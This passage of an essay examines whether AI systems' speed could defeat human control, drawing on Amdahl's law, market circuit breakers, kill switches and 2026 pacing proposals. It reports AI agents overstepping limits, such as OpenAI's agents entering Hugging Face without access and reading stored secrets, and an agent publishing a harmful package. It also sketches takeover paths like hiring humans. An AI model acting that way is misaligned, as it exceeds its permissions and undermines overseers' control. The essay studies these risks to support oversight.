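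Another reader compared a hundredfold speed advantage to a contest where one side can act on only four days a year. That side would be in serious trouble even if it planned its moves in perfect secrecy. But the comparison assumes that the faster side can do everything a hundred times faster, including its work in the physical world.

### Amdahl's law

How much faster does a whole job become if only part of it speeds up? The answer is a formula known as Amdahl's law, after Gene Amdahl, a computer designer at IBM who made the underlying argument in 1967. If *p* is the share of the original time that goes on the part that speeds up, and *s* is how many times faster that part becomes, then

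*total speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)*

Suppose people spend 90 days of a 100-day project reading, calculating and writing, and the other 10 waiting for deliveries and returned calls. Software that works 1,000 times faster reduces the 90 days to about two hours, but the waiting still takes 10 days. With *p* = 0.9 and *s* = 1,000, the whole project is about 9.9 times faster. Increasing *s* to Critch's ten million makes almost no difference, as the table shows.

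| Share of the work that speeds up | Total speed-up if software is 10 times faster | If 1,000 times faster | If 10 million times faster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 per cent | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 90 per cent | 5.3 | 9.9 | 10 |
| 99 per cent | 9.2 | 91 | 100 |
| 100 per cent | 10 | 1,000 | 10 million |

Faster software doesn't make machinery move faster, as Sandberg observed. One of Critch's readers gave the example of a military drone that has to wait for an operator's permission before it fires. Software that took over the drone could skip the wait, but the drone wouldn't fly any faster. Kinetic energy increases with the square of speed, so flying 100 times as fast would take at least 10,000 times the energy, and existing drones aren't built for that.

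Factories also need time to make things, and people persuaded to do something still do it at a human pace. Another reader therefore asked for a concrete example of an attack that a machine could carry out because of its speed and people could not. The reader accepted that AI might be dangerous but wanted evidence that thinking faster would let it do more.

### Digital targets, hired hands and tenfold advantages

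One reply to the physical objection is that much of the economy is already digital. Bank balances, share holdings, hospital appointments and food orders are records in computers, and software can change or delete them without moving anything. For this kind of harm, *p* is close to 1. Software also controls much machinery, such as valves and circuit breakers, and it can disconnect a power station in a moment even though building one takes years. Amdahl's law therefore offers much less protection against a system that only has to break things than against one that has to build them.

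An intruder can also choose targets it can damage through a network and ignore any that would take months of physical work. Nobody chooses where accidents happen, but the worst fast ones also tend to happen where software can act directly.

A second reply is that an AI system without a body could hire people to act for it. Some of Critch's readers imagined one earning money from many online jobs at once, setting up companies and sending employees wherever someone had to appear in person. This would let the system do more, but the employees would still need time to travel and sleep, and they would ask awkward questions. Hiring more of them would save time only when they could divide the work. Opening the accounts it needed might also be slow. The agent that published a harmful package in Anthropic's tests had trouble finding an e-mail provider that didn't require a phone number.

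A third reply is that even a tenfold advantage may be enough. Suppose an attack takes people 50 hours and a company needs 10 hours to respond, so the company has plenty of time. Both sides then get software that works 1,000 times faster than people. If the software can do 90 per cent of the attack, the attack takes about 5 hours. The company spends half its response time diagnosing the problem, which software can do, and the other half getting people to agree, which it can't. Its response therefore also takes about 5 hours, and it may no longer finish before the attack does.

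The slow parts of a job limit how much attackers and defenders gain from faster software, and the side with the smaller share of slow work gains more. Defenders usually have to notify people and get permission, so they may well gain less. But a tenfold speed-up would matter little for a plan that would normally take decades. A 20-year takeover would still take two years, which is long enough for people to notice and object if they are watching.

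### Thinking is not enough

In a 2008 essay, Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of *Wired* magazine, used the word "thinkism" for the belief that enough intelligence can solve a problem by thought alone. He was criticising predictions that a superhuman AI would quickly cure ageing and transform the world. He argued that nobody can work out how cells age just by studying what is already known, because much of the necessary information doesn't exist yet. Researchers have to run experiments to get it, and living things take time to respond.

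Sienicki and Sienicki make a similar point about AI research. Software may write and test ideas much faster, but the full development cycle may not get shorter if researchers still have to wait for computing power, new hardware, validation or management decisions.

This is a strong objection to scenarios like Yudkowsky's, in which an AI quickly invents molecular machinery. It is weaker against a system that uses what people already know. An intruder can exploit a published software flaw without making a scientific discovery, and an accident doesn't require one either.

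Narayanan and Kapoor make a broader objection in *AI as Normal Technology*. They distinguish a system's intelligence from its power (its ability to change its surroundings) and argue that people should focus on limiting its power. They also expect organisations to try AI in less important work before trusting it with critical systems. If a system badly misunderstood its instructions, the organisation would probably find out early, while the system's mistakes still did little harm.

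The incidents of 2026 weaken this argument in one respect, because OpenAI's agents got into Hugging Face without anyone giving them access. A good record can also mislead. Power Peg, for example, caused no trouble in the years Knight used it and failed only after programmers changed the software around it. The argument is still a good reason to doubt that companies will casually give a system of modest ability everything it needs to take over the world.

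Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that AI will become much better than trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests. Even with the same success rate, a system that made thousands of phone calls would recruit many more helpers than a person who made a few. But persuading someone to help overthrow a government is much harder than persuading her to answer a few questions. The success rate may be close to zero, and everyone who refuses becomes a possible witness.

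### Errors at speed

A modest system makes mistakes, and extra speed only makes them happen sooner. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues reported that leading AI systems still did well at some difficult tasks but failed at simpler ones, and struggled to recover from basic errors in longer pieces of work. Models have improved since, but any long plan still depends heavily on reliability. If each step has a 99 per cent chance of success and every step must succeed, a plan of 100 steps works about 37 per cent of the time and a plan of 500 steps works less than 1 per cent of the time, however fast the system runs.

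An unreliable system is more likely to cause an accident but less likely to succeed in a takeover. Knight lost money because its software made erroneous trades, and at 1,500 trades a second the losses grew quickly. If a system tried to seize control, its errors could ruin the plan and alert the people it was trying to avoid.

A fast system can sometimes make up for a low success rate by making more attempts. Suppose an intruder has a 1 per cent chance of breaking into a computer on each attempt. The first failures set off an alarm, and the defenders need an hour to respond. At three attempts an hour, the intruder has about a 3 per cent chance of getting in before they respond. At 300 attempts an hour, the chance is about 95 per cent, although the intruder is no more skilful.

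This calculation assumes that each attempt takes little effort and has its own independent chance of success. Copies of one model often share blind spots, so if the first copy fails because it has misunderstood the target, the other 299 may fail for the same reason. Repetition can help an intruder guess a password, but it is of little use when the first serious mistake is final, as when a conspirator's plan leaks.

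### Would the argument condemn the telegraph?

One objection listed by AI Impacts is that the argument from speed would count against many technologies. Before 1866, news took about ten days to cross the Atlantic by ship. A working telegraph cable then cut this to minutes, and markets and diplomacy sped up. If people lose control whenever events move faster, they should have lost much of it then, and more with railways, telephones and e-mail. Since the argument implies that all these inventions would lead to disaster, it is probably flawed.

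However, the telegraph also carried warnings and orders, so people could respond faster too. It sped up messages, but people still made the decisions. The argument is stronger when a technology speeds up actions but not the response to them, as happened at Knight.

The argument that speed makes a system dangerous is most convincing for systems that act without approval, in situations their designers did not foresee, where people can't easily undo the results. Some AI agents fit this description, but many other uses of AI don't. Airbags act without approval, but their designers prepared for the crashes in which they deploy. A very fast program that sorts photographs can make thousands of mistakes without doing lasting harm, because people can correct them.

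### What an argument for extinction has to show

AI Impacts also objects that human extinction is such an extraordinary outcome that anyone who predicts it needs very strong evidence. In their failure-mode analysis, Sienicki and Sienicki consider three permanent outcomes that this evidence would have to cover: humanity dies out, civilisation collapses beyond recovery, or people survive but lose any real influence over the future.

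For a path that runs through a disaster, they describe a chain like this:

1. An AI system, or people using one, starts a harmful process.
2. The process has serious effects in the real world.
3. The effects spread widely.
4. People fail to stop them.
5. The result is a catastrophe for civilisation as a whole.
6. People fail to preserve or rebuild what they need, and the loss becomes permanent.

Some steps may happen together, but each needs its own evidence. A worm that infects every vulnerable computer within minutes is evidence for the third step and perhaps the fourth. It provides almost no evidence for the sixth, because people live in many places, depend on computers to different degrees and can often rebuild.

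Sienicki and Sienicki write the probability of a permanent outcome as

*P(permanent outcome) = P(catastrophe) × (1 − Q) + P(permanent outcome without a catastrophe)*

where *Q* is the chance that people avoid all three permanent outcomes once a catastrophe has happened. Purely for illustration, if a catastrophe has a 10 per cent chance and *Q* is 99 per cent, the first part comes to 0.1 per cent. The second part covers cases such as a gradual loss of influence, in which no single disaster occurs. Sienicki and Sienicki give no figures, and nobody has a reliable way to measure *Q*.

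They also warn that a timing gap doesn't prove people have lost control. They define the gap as important changes to deployed AI systems coming more often than people can assess them and respond, so it concerns fast technological change more than fast action. Existing restrictions may already cover a new ability, and a company can postpone a release until its safeguards are ready. The same caution applies to fast action. A supervisor can't react to a program within a millisecond, but this does no harm if the program is only allowed to read files.

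Speed helps a system most while damage is spreading and people are trying to stop it, and least during recovery, which can take years and doesn't require survivors to act within minutes. To prevent recovery, the system would have to keep fighting people who now knew about it, which takes persistence and strategy.

The most plausible exception is a fast failure that sets off something already capable of enormous harm. In a flash war between nuclear powers, the weapons would cause the destruction, so the software would only have to make a mistake quickly. Even then, some people might survive, so the claim that the war would cause extinction would need further argument.

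Even if people should demand strong evidence before believing that a catastrophe will happen, weaker evidence may still justify acting to prevent one. A 0.1 per cent chance of killing eight billion people amounts to an expected eight million deaths, and governments spend heavily to prevent far fewer. But that figure is only as reliable as the probability used to calculate it. If *Q* were 99.9 per cent instead of 99 per cent, the chance would fall to 0.01 per cent and the expected deaths to 800,000.

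### What specialists expect

For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Saeri, Graham and colleagues asked 272 specialists to judge 24 kinds of AI risk. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's reasons and can then revise their answers, over three rounds between September and November 2025. For the risks they knew about, the experts estimated how likely different levels of harm were over the next five years.

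The study defined "catastrophic" harm as, for example, more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or the collapse of democracy worldwide. Knight's loss would count as "severe", one level lower, and more than 200 such losses would be needed to reach the $100 billion threshold. Most of the harms the study counts as catastrophic would be much smaller than human extinction.

The experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10 per cent chance of causing catastrophic harm if organisations and governments took no additional measures against AI risks. Their average estimate was 21.5 per cent for AI with dangerous capabilities, 21 per cent for AI-assisted weapons and cyberattacks, and 16.6 per cent for competition between developers or countries. With practical, affordable safeguards, these estimates fell to about 12, 12 and 7 per cent.

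Speed was not one of the 24 risks the experts rated. The category of dangerous capabilities, for example, includes deception and weapons development, so a high rating there could reflect fear of very able systems. We therefore can't infer from the ratings whether the experts think a fast system could cause a catastrophe without superior intelligence.

The percentages also depend heavily on where the researchers set the threshold. Saeri and colleagues note that forecasting tournaments with much stricter definitions, such as 800 million deaths, produced estimates of 0.01 to 0.35 per cent by 2030. They also acknowledge that volunteers for such a survey may be unusually worried about AI, and that specialists often rate extreme outcomes as more likely than proven forecasters do.

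Some of the experts' written comments discuss speed or modest systems. Saeri and colleagues published only a selection, so the comments show how particular experts reason but not how many agree. One expert worried that agents would "coordinate and exploit vulnerabilities faster than humans can intervene". That is close to the argument from speed, but the same expert's concern about loss of control was with systems at least as generally capable as people. Another feared that society would come to depend on millions of interacting agents and could no longer switch them off to find out what had gone wrong.

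A third expert expected many narrow systems, each with a limited goal such as raising profits or managing a power grid. Of the published comments, this one comes closest to describing a modest system. The expert predicted many smaller failures that do real economic and social harm, and thought an all-or-nothing outcome within five years was less likely than people who expect a single superintelligence do.

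## How can people keep control of systems faster than they are?

When a system can finish its work before anyone understands what it is doing, people have to decide in advance what it will do in an emergency. Airbag designers do this, and so did the exchange whose software paused E-mini trading for five seconds in 2010. AI companies have started to do something similar with "if-then commitments", which are promises to add certain safeguards if a model proves able to do some dangerous thing. In *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, Karnofsky (2024) admits that many of these commitments are vague and thinly justified, and compares them to the first version of a product, which a company releases early and improves with use.

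People who write emergency rules in advance don't know what the emergency will look like. A rule with a simple trigger, such as a price reaching a set level, can work even if nobody understands the cause of the trouble. But it will sometimes stop something harmless, and it does nothing about a danger its trigger doesn't measure.

### Automatic halts

A circuit breaker halts activity automatically when some measure crosses a threshold. American stock exchanges adopted one for the whole market after 19 October 1987, when the Dow fell 22.6 per cent. Connault's *Price discovery during market wide circuit breakers* reports that it triggered only once before 2020, in October 1997.

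The current thresholds, which the SEC approved in 2012, are based on how far the S&P 500 falls from its close on the previous day. A fall of 7 per cent stops trading for 15 minutes on every American stock exchange. A fall of 13 per cent stops it for another 15 minutes, and a fall of 20 per cent ends trading for the day. From 3:25 p.m., shortly before the market closes, only the 20 per cent threshold applies.

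In March 2020, as the coronavirus spread, the index reached the 7 per cent threshold on four days. The World Federation of Exchanges, the exchanges' trade body, found that selling pressure eased after these halts and that prices became more informative. *Do Market-Wide Circuit Breakers Calm the Markets or Panic Them?* reports that prices swung more widely just after trading resumed and that the gap between buying and selling prices grew, but that buyers returned, especially for the shares that had fallen furthest.

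Four halts in a single crisis are too few to show whether the rule works. MIT Sloan reports that Hui Chen, a finance professor at MIT, asked whether it was necessary to pause so often during "a major fundamental shock". A pause is most useful when prices have fallen by mistake, as they did in 2010, because it gives buyers time to find the mistake. In March 2020, however, investors had good reason to think companies were worth less.

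On 4 January 2016, China introduced a circuit breaker tied to the CSI 300, an index of 300 large companies. A 5 per cent move in the index stopped trading for 15 minutes, and a 7 per cent move closed the market for the day. Prices fell through both thresholds on the first day and again on 7 January, when trading ended within half an hour. The regulator suspended the rule from 8 January.

On the first day, the market fell from one threshold to the other in about seven minutes after the pause. A sales trader in Hong Kong told Bloomberg that investors had "rushed to the door" (report reproduced in Treacy, 2016, *China's Seven-Minute Selling Frenzy Shows Circuit-Breaker Risks*).

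### Do traders rush to sell before a halt?

Suppose a fund has to raise cash today, the index is already down 6 per cent, and trading may stop at 7 per cent. The fund has a reason to sell now, before a halt. Other funds reason the same way, and their sales push the index to the threshold. Economists call this the *magnet effect*. Chen, Petukhov and colleagues (2024), in *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers*, built a model in which prices swing much more violently as the market nears a halt, which makes the halt more likely. They report that market data support the model's predictions.

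Other evidence conflicts with this. The World Federation of Exchanges found that traders held back from aggressive trading just before the halts of March 2020. The MIT Golub Center for Finance and Policy found that prices fell faster as they neared the threshold, but it also cited the New York Stock Exchange's finding that on three of the four days the market then steadied near a 7 per cent loss for most of the day. A faster fall is weak evidence anyway, since prices also fall faster when bad news is spreading.

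Studies of China's circuit breakers also disagree. Kim, Suardi and Zhao, in *Unintended consequences of market-wide circuit breakers in China*, conclude that the halts failed to steady the market and added to volatility. *Do Circuit Breakers Impede Trading Behavior?* found no magnet effect between the two thresholds. The episode lasted only four trading days, so these studies had very little data.

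The spacing between the halts probably mattered. Traders have little reason to panic over a 15-minute wait, but they have a strong reason to sell at once if they expect trading to stop until the next day. In China, the market closed for the day if it fell only two percentage points beyond the level that triggered the first halt, while in the United States it would have to fall another 13 points. No regulator has tested this explanation by changing only the spacing.

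A halt in one security can also disrupt trading in others. After 2010, American exchanges began pausing trading in individual shares for five minutes when their prices moved too far. On 24 August 2015, these rules caused nearly 1,300 pauses in 471 shares and funds. Traders couldn't easily value a fund while some of the shares it held weren't trading, so the fund's price became less reliable.

Outside markets, the hard part of designing an automatic cutoff is choosing what to measure. On 19 July 2026, OpenAI's agents read 956 stored passwords and other secrets while staff tried to understand an alert. A rule that disconnected any run after it had read 20 secrets might have stopped them without staff having to understand the alert first. But someone would have had to think of counting secrets beforehand, and an agent that did damage in another way would not have triggered the rule.

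### Kill switches

A kill switch stops a particular system instead of the whole market. Under European Union rules that have applied since January 2018, a firm that trades by algorithm must be able to immediately cancel all its unfilled orders on every exchange. Its monitoring must produce an alert within five seconds of a problem. Exchanges must also be able to cancel a firm's orders.

American rules rely more on automatic limits. The SEC's 2010 Market Access Rule requires brokers to have controls that block orders above preset financial limits before they reach an exchange. Knight Capital broke this rule in 2012. The futures regulator, the CFTC, proposed in 2015 requiring trading firms to have kill switches too, but withdrew the proposal in 2020 and adopted general principles instead.

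Knight's case supports automatic limits. Its staff were already able to disconnect the faulty software but looked for the fault instead, so a faster off switch would have saved little time.

A switch also can't undo what has already happened. If Knight had cancelled every waiting order, it would still have owned the shares it had already bought. Stopping halfway can even create a new risk. A firm that buys shares in one place and sells a matching future in another is protected against a fall only once both trades are complete. If the switch cancels one of them, the firm is left with an unintended bet on the price.

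### Slowing systems down by design

People can also make a system slower from the start. IEX, which became a full US stock exchange in 2016, sends incoming orders through 38 miles of coiled optical fibre, which delays them by 350 millionths of a second. The delay gives IEX's own software time to detect price changes elsewhere and adjust certain waiting orders. A fast trader who saw the change first is then too late to trade against those orders at the old price.

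In *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race* (2015), economists Eric Budish, Peter Cramton and John Shim proposed a larger change. Exchanges would hold auctions at short intervals, for example every tenth of a second, and fill all the orders in an auction at a single price. The economists had studied brief price differences between an S&P 500 future and a fund that tracks the same index. As traders got faster, the typical difference lasted 97 milliseconds in 2005 and 7 milliseconds in 2011, but the profit from each one hardly changed.

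Suppose one firm hears news a tenth of a millisecond before its rival. If an exchange handles orders one at a time, the faster firm always gets its order in first. If the exchange instead holds an auction every 100 milliseconds, the faster firm has an advantage only when an auction falls within that tenth of a millisecond, a chance of one in a thousand. Otherwise both firms get their orders in, and the one that offers the better price wins.

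These measures make speed less profitable, and so reduce the gain that drives firms into the competitive trap, but they don't give a supervisor time to think. IEX's delay is about 700 times shorter than a person's reaction time, and even a tenth of a second is too short for anyone to press a button. Few exchanges have chosen these measures. The Taiwan Stock Exchange matched orders in auctions every five seconds until March 2020, when it switched to the continuous trading that most large exchanges use.

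Rate limits can slow a process enough for people to intervene. Suppose a program and all its copies copy themselves every minute, and people need an hour to stop them. Without a limit, the number of copies would double 60 times in that hour, unless they ran out of computers first. If a rate limit makes each doubling take ten minutes, the number doubles only six times, and people have to deal with 64 copies. However, the limit has to apply to all the copies together. If 1,000 copies may each send ten messages a minute, together they can send 10,000 a minute.

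Software companies often release an update to a few users first. CrowdStrike's faulty update of July 2024 crashed about 8.5 million computers, and the company took 78 minutes to withdraw it. If CrowdStrike had first sent it to 1 per cent of those computers and waited two hours, about 85,000 would have crashed. The company afterwards promised to stage its releases.

Staging is less attractive for urgent security repairs. In the speech *Agents of change*, the Bank of England's deputy governor for financial stability warned that attackers can study a new patch to find the flaw it repairs, then attack anyone who hasn't installed it (Breeden, 2026). She also cited the CrowdStrike failure as an example of patching that itself causes disruption. Issuing a patch in stages reduces the risk of crashing every customer's systems, but it leaves more customers open to attack in the meantime.

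### Waiting periods for new AI models

The 2026 proposals to slow AI development also use a delay fixed in advance, though they mostly concern fast technological change. In June, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei compared political institutions to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a day to say hello. In September, he published the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*.

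The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* sets out Amodei's reasons for pacing development. AI systems had begun to help build their successors, which could speed up progress further. The attack on Hugging Face had shown agents going well beyond their task, and Amodei thought that within six to twelve months more capable agents could do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. He argued that researchers could learn a great deal from existing models if they had another year or two before models reached critical abilities. This last argument depends on whether safety research would advance during a delay, which nobody can know beforehand.

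On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic would wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve the abilities of later ones. He recommended a longer wait of 60 to 90 days, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. Anthropic also postponed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, to January. The company said the delay had helped it find and fix more than 18,000 security problems in its internal systems.

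A 14-day wait adds little to development time at present, about 8 per cent if a company takes six months to develop each model. It would matter much more if AI systems could build their successors in a day, because each generation would then take 15 days instead of one. If each model built the next, there could be at most 26 generations a year with a 14-day wait, six with a 60-day wait and four with a 90-day wait. Amodei says that AI can't yet build its own successor without people but may be able to in the near future, so the rule is mainly a precaution.

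The wait has several gaps. Older models can keep doing capability research while the newest one is on hold. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that Anthropic has also continued smaller-scale research, which Amodei expects will recover some of the six weeks. The wait doesn't cover safety and security work. That makes sense, but Anthropic decides which work counts as safety research, and a better method of training a model to follow instructions may also make the model more capable.

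Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that outsiders can't check any of this, since they never saw the original training date and won't see the new one. Anthropic had told investors about a delay of more than a month in October, before it sold shares to the public. The commentary treats this as a sign that the schedule did change, because false statements in such a disclosure carry legal risk.

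Independent evaluators inside the company could check more than outsiders can. Johnson (2026) reports in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* that Anthropic has given several organisations, including METR, "employee-like access". In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger thezvi welcomes the commitment but thinks the companies are giving evaluators less access than they promised, partly to protect trade secrets.

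Amodei would prefer a law that lets regulators block the training or use of a model that crosses a capability threshold without matching improvements in safety, according to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*. He gave no values for the thresholds, and choosing them would be difficult. A stock exchange can halt trading when prices fall 7 per cent because everyone agrees on the price of a share, but there is no similarly agreed measure of AI capability. OpenAI suggested using perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, but its chief scientist acknowledged that companies' scores are hard to compare and don't fully reflect the gains from step-by-step reasoning, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic之后OpenAI也呼吁放缓AI发展* (2026).

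### Automated defence

By Amdahl's law, AI gives a larger overall speedup to the side of a contest that depends less on slow human work. This weakens an objection listed by AI Impacts, that AI may speed up protection as much as harm. If both sides did become ten times faster, perhaps nothing would change.

A defender who controls a whole system can automate most of the response. When Claude published the harmful package, PyPI's security software removed it before anyone at Anthropic noticed. Defenders are worse off when many organisations have to act. Breeden points out that AI is finding many flaws, and that patching has to happen quickly across banks, their technology suppliers, energy and telecoms. Even if software finds a flaw in an hour, a power company may wait until after working hours to restart its computers and apply the patch.

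The strongest models usually reach trusted users first. Breeden says openly available models may lag the best closed ones by only four to eight months, which gives defenders roughly that long to find and repair flaws before attackers have equally good tools. That may not be enough time. Owners of vulnerable computers had about six months to install the patch against the Slammer worm, and many still hadn't done so when it spread.

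Danielsson and Uthemann, whose model suggested that faster investors make crises more likely, describe a "defender's dilemma" in which an attacker needs to find only one weakness, while the defender has to watch the entire system. The dilemma applies to breaking in, but a serious attack usually takes many steps after that, and a defender who catches any one of them may be able to stop the attack.

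Danielsson and Uthemann propose that central banks and regulators develop their own AI systems, with direct links to those of private firms. An authority could then ask, for example, how a bank's software would respond to a sudden fall in prices, without waiting for staff on both sides to arrange a meeting. They also want automated crisis facilities that would lend or intervene as soon as certain conditions were met, while officials were still trying to understand the problem.

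An automated facility might have lent to Silicon Valley Bank within minutes on the Thursday of its run, but it would not have lent much because the bank had pledged so few assets beforehand. Banks would have to pledge far more in advance for fast lending to be useful.

Danielsson and Uthemann note that policymakers like to keep their intentions ambiguous, and such a facility would also remove some of that ambiguity. If banks know exactly when a rescue will come, they can rely on it and take bigger risks, and traders can plan around the trigger.

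By their own argument, AI does well in ordinary times, when it has plenty of similar cases to learn from, but badly in a crisis, because each crisis unfolds differently. Firms may therefore trust it most just before it fails, and so may central banks. A simple rule of lending against good assets may be safer than a sophisticated system designed to diagnose the crisis.

### Defences that cause trouble

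Fast defences have sometimes added to the harm. In August 2003, somebody released a worm called Welchia that broke into computers to remove another worm, Blaster, and install Microsoft's patch. Its search for more computers to repair clogged networks with traffic and slowed check-in at Air Canada. The automatic stops that trading firms had set to protect themselves also made the flash crash of 2010 worse.

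Two automatic systems can also drive each other to extremes. In 2011, Michael Eisen, a biologist at Berkeley, noticed that two booksellers on Amazon were each asking more than a million dollars for a textbook about flies. One seller's software set its price slightly below the other's, at 0.9983 times as much. The other seller's software set its price at 1.270589 times the first one's, perhaps because that seller didn't own a copy and would have had to buy one. Together, these rules raised both prices by about 27 per cent each time both programs had responded. The prices reached over $23 million before someone stepped in.

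Each program's rule was reasonable on its own. If the product of the two numbers had been less than one, the prices would have fallen towards zero. The same arithmetic would apply to two automated defences that respond to each other. If each responds a little more strongly than the last move against it, the conflict grows with every exchange, and faster systems go through more exchanges before anyone notices.

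Speed can also make a response more stable. People can't steer a process that grows too much before their corrections take effect, but a machine whose corrections take effect much sooner sometimes can. An automatic defence can calm things down or make them worse, depending on how strongly it responds and how other systems react. The booksellers whose prices rose to absurd levels could have prevented this by setting a maximum.

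The Bank of England is experimenting with simulated markets to see which features of AI agents make them move as a herd. The Bank for International Settlements' innovation hub and the German central bank are taking part. These simulations could also test whether safeguards interfere with one another, so that people don't first find out in a real crisis. But a simulation can only include behaviour that its designers build in or that the agents happen to show.

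Firms can prepare to recover from an attack without predicting who or what will carry it out. Breeden raised the possibility that important firms should have completely separate backup systems, or be able to rebuild from empty machines. She also asked whether one bank should be able to provide another's basic services during a disruption, as banks in Ukraine arranged to do in 2022. In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor also prefer resilience to drastic restrictions, and argue that measures designed to control a superintelligence would make matters worse if AI turns out to be an ordinary technology.

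### How well people watch machines

A person who supervises a reliable machine has to pay attention while almost nothing happens. Norman Mackworth, a psychologist working for the Royal Air Force, studied this problem in the 1940s because radar operators were missing submarines. For two hours, his volunteers watched a pointer move round a blank dial in small steps and reported the occasional double step. They missed about 16 per cent of the double steps in the first half-hour and about 26 per cent in the second.

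People also watch less carefully once they trust a machine. In *Performance Consequences of Automation-Induced "Complacency"* (1993), Raja Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh had volunteers do several simulated flying tasks by hand while an automatic system managed the engines. The volunteers detected about 33 per cent of the system's failures when its reliability was constant, and about 82 per cent when its reliability kept changing. Volunteers whose only task was to watch the engines caught almost every failure.

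An automatic assistant can even make people worse at a job they could do alone. In *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999), Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick tested students on another simulated flight. Some had a computer aid that gave no alert for six events that the instruments clearly showed. Students without the aid responded correctly to 97 per cent of these events, and students with it to 59 per cent.

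The participants were mostly students in short laboratory sessions, so the exact percentages don't apply to a trained operator in a control room. But the Patriot crews made a similar mistake with real missiles, and He and colleagues found that code reviewers commented on a smaller share of changes as the number of changes grew.

Supervisors also need time to take over. In *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles* (2017), Alexander Eriksson and Neville Stanton report that drivers in a simulator took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds to resume control of an automated car when they were asked to and nothing was wrong. A supervisor of software agents may have far more to catch up on than a driver, who can see most of the situation by looking at the road.

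Some of these weaknesses have remedies. Airport scanners insert pictures of weapons into images of ordinary luggage, which gives screeners something to find and shows their employer how many they miss. A software company could hide a few deliberate faults among its agents' changes for the same reasons, but it would have to make sure nobody released them by accident.

Another option is to require a person's approval only when a mistake would be serious. Suppose an agent takes 10,000 actions in an hour and a person needs two minutes to check each one. Checking them all would occupy more than 330 people. If only 50 of the actions could delete data or send money outside the company, two people could check those 50 within the hour.

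If a supervisor must approve serious actions, somebody has to decide in advance which actions are serious. The attackers who used Claude for espionage in 2025 split their operation into small tasks that looked harmless, and a list of dangerous actions could miss such a plan. The supervisor also has to understand what she is approving. In an earlier British survey of the financial industry, only a third of the firms that used AI said they completely understood it, according to Slaughter and May's *New winds blowing*.

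Breeden said in June 2026 that firms probably couldn't keep a person in the loop for everything an agent does, and that British financial rules had not anticipated autonomous agents. Seers (2026) described this as a possible change of position after years of the Bank of England insisting that existing rules were enough. In January, a committee of MPs had accused the Bank and another regulator of a "wait-and-see approach" that exposed the public to serious harm, according to Computer Weekly's *Bank of England explores trading ‘kill switches’ to contain AI meltdowns*.

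The Bank is therefore considering controls for the whole market, including circuit breakers or kill switches that would limit or stop trading if faulty AI models caused a collapse. It is still studying the idea and has not announced a rule. Breeden also said that trading firms were still using autonomous AI mostly for lower-risk work such as research, so regulators may have some time to test these controls before they need them.

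### Who may press the switch

A company can stop an agent that it runs on its own computers if it knows where all the copies are. This is harder when several companies' agents work together. Reid and colleagues distinguish three situations. In the first, a single organisation governs every agent and can stop them all. In the second, several organisations share an environment under agreed rules, and none can stop the whole system alone. In the third, the open internet, no central authority governs the agents, and an organisation may be able to do little more than disconnect its own.

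Even inside one company, the person who first notices trouble may not be allowed to act. OpenAI's on-call staff in June 2026 saw no need to stop a run whose agents were using a server as a message board. Knight's technology staff had no clear guidance on when to disconnect a faulty program. If a company wants the night shift to stop a system within a minute, it has to give them that authority, accept some false alarms, and promise not to punish people for them.

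Too many switches can also be a problem. If anyone in a large organisation can halt its payments, so can an angry employee or an intruder. Requiring two people to agree makes misuse less likely but brings back some coordination delay. One compromise is to let one person order a short pause and require more people to extend it. A five-minute pause does little damage in most systems and gives other staff time to find out what is wrong. Systems that are dangerous to stop even briefly, such as hospital ventilators, instead need a backup that can take over.

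AI companies have some experience of longer pauses. In August 2026, OpenAI paused one kind of training for two weeks and kept its largest planned run on hold, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas*. In September it paused training and evaluation of its most capable models, and said this put it at a real competitive disadvantage. Before selling its shares, Anthropic warned investors that safety measures could slow its progress relative to competitors. Outsiders can't easily tell how much such measures set the companies back. Anthropic's shares rose about 7 per cent the morning its delay became news, though index funds also had to buy them that day.

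Rivals have not clearly followed Anthropic's example. OpenAI and Google kept releasing frequent updates while Anthropic postponed its next model, Rojas reports. Siddiqui (2026) reports in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had told staff in September that he might try to coordinate a voluntary pause with other companies, though getting them to agree might be difficult. He and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, later argued for shared safety standards so that more cautious companies wouldn't fall behind.

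Competition law complicates such agreements, because rivals who agree to produce less are normally breaking it, even if they say they are doing so for safety. Inc. Russia reports that Altman said he had struggled to find a way to slow down that didn't look like collusion or shut out smaller competitors. Amodei acknowledged in September that some forms of coordination would need government support. He has suggested that Congress could give a federal agency the power to decide when a pause is necessary.

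Congress may not agree on how far to restrict AI. Amodei considers a complete halt "infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then develop powerful AI first. Democratic congressman Greg Casar has proposed a permanent ban on AI too powerful for people to control, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*.

American stock exchanges can all stop trading at a 7 per cent fall without losing business to one another, because the same rule binds them all. But an American law on AI would not stop a Chinese company. OpenAI has proposed an international body that could slow frontier development when necessary (The Decoder's *OpenAI now says "entirely automating everything is not the future we want"* (2026)). The governments that would have to create it showed little interest in Amodei's first essay. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally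 Discovered the Hardest Test* that President Trump rejected a slowdown and China's *Global Times* called the proposal an attempt to hold back Chinese AI.
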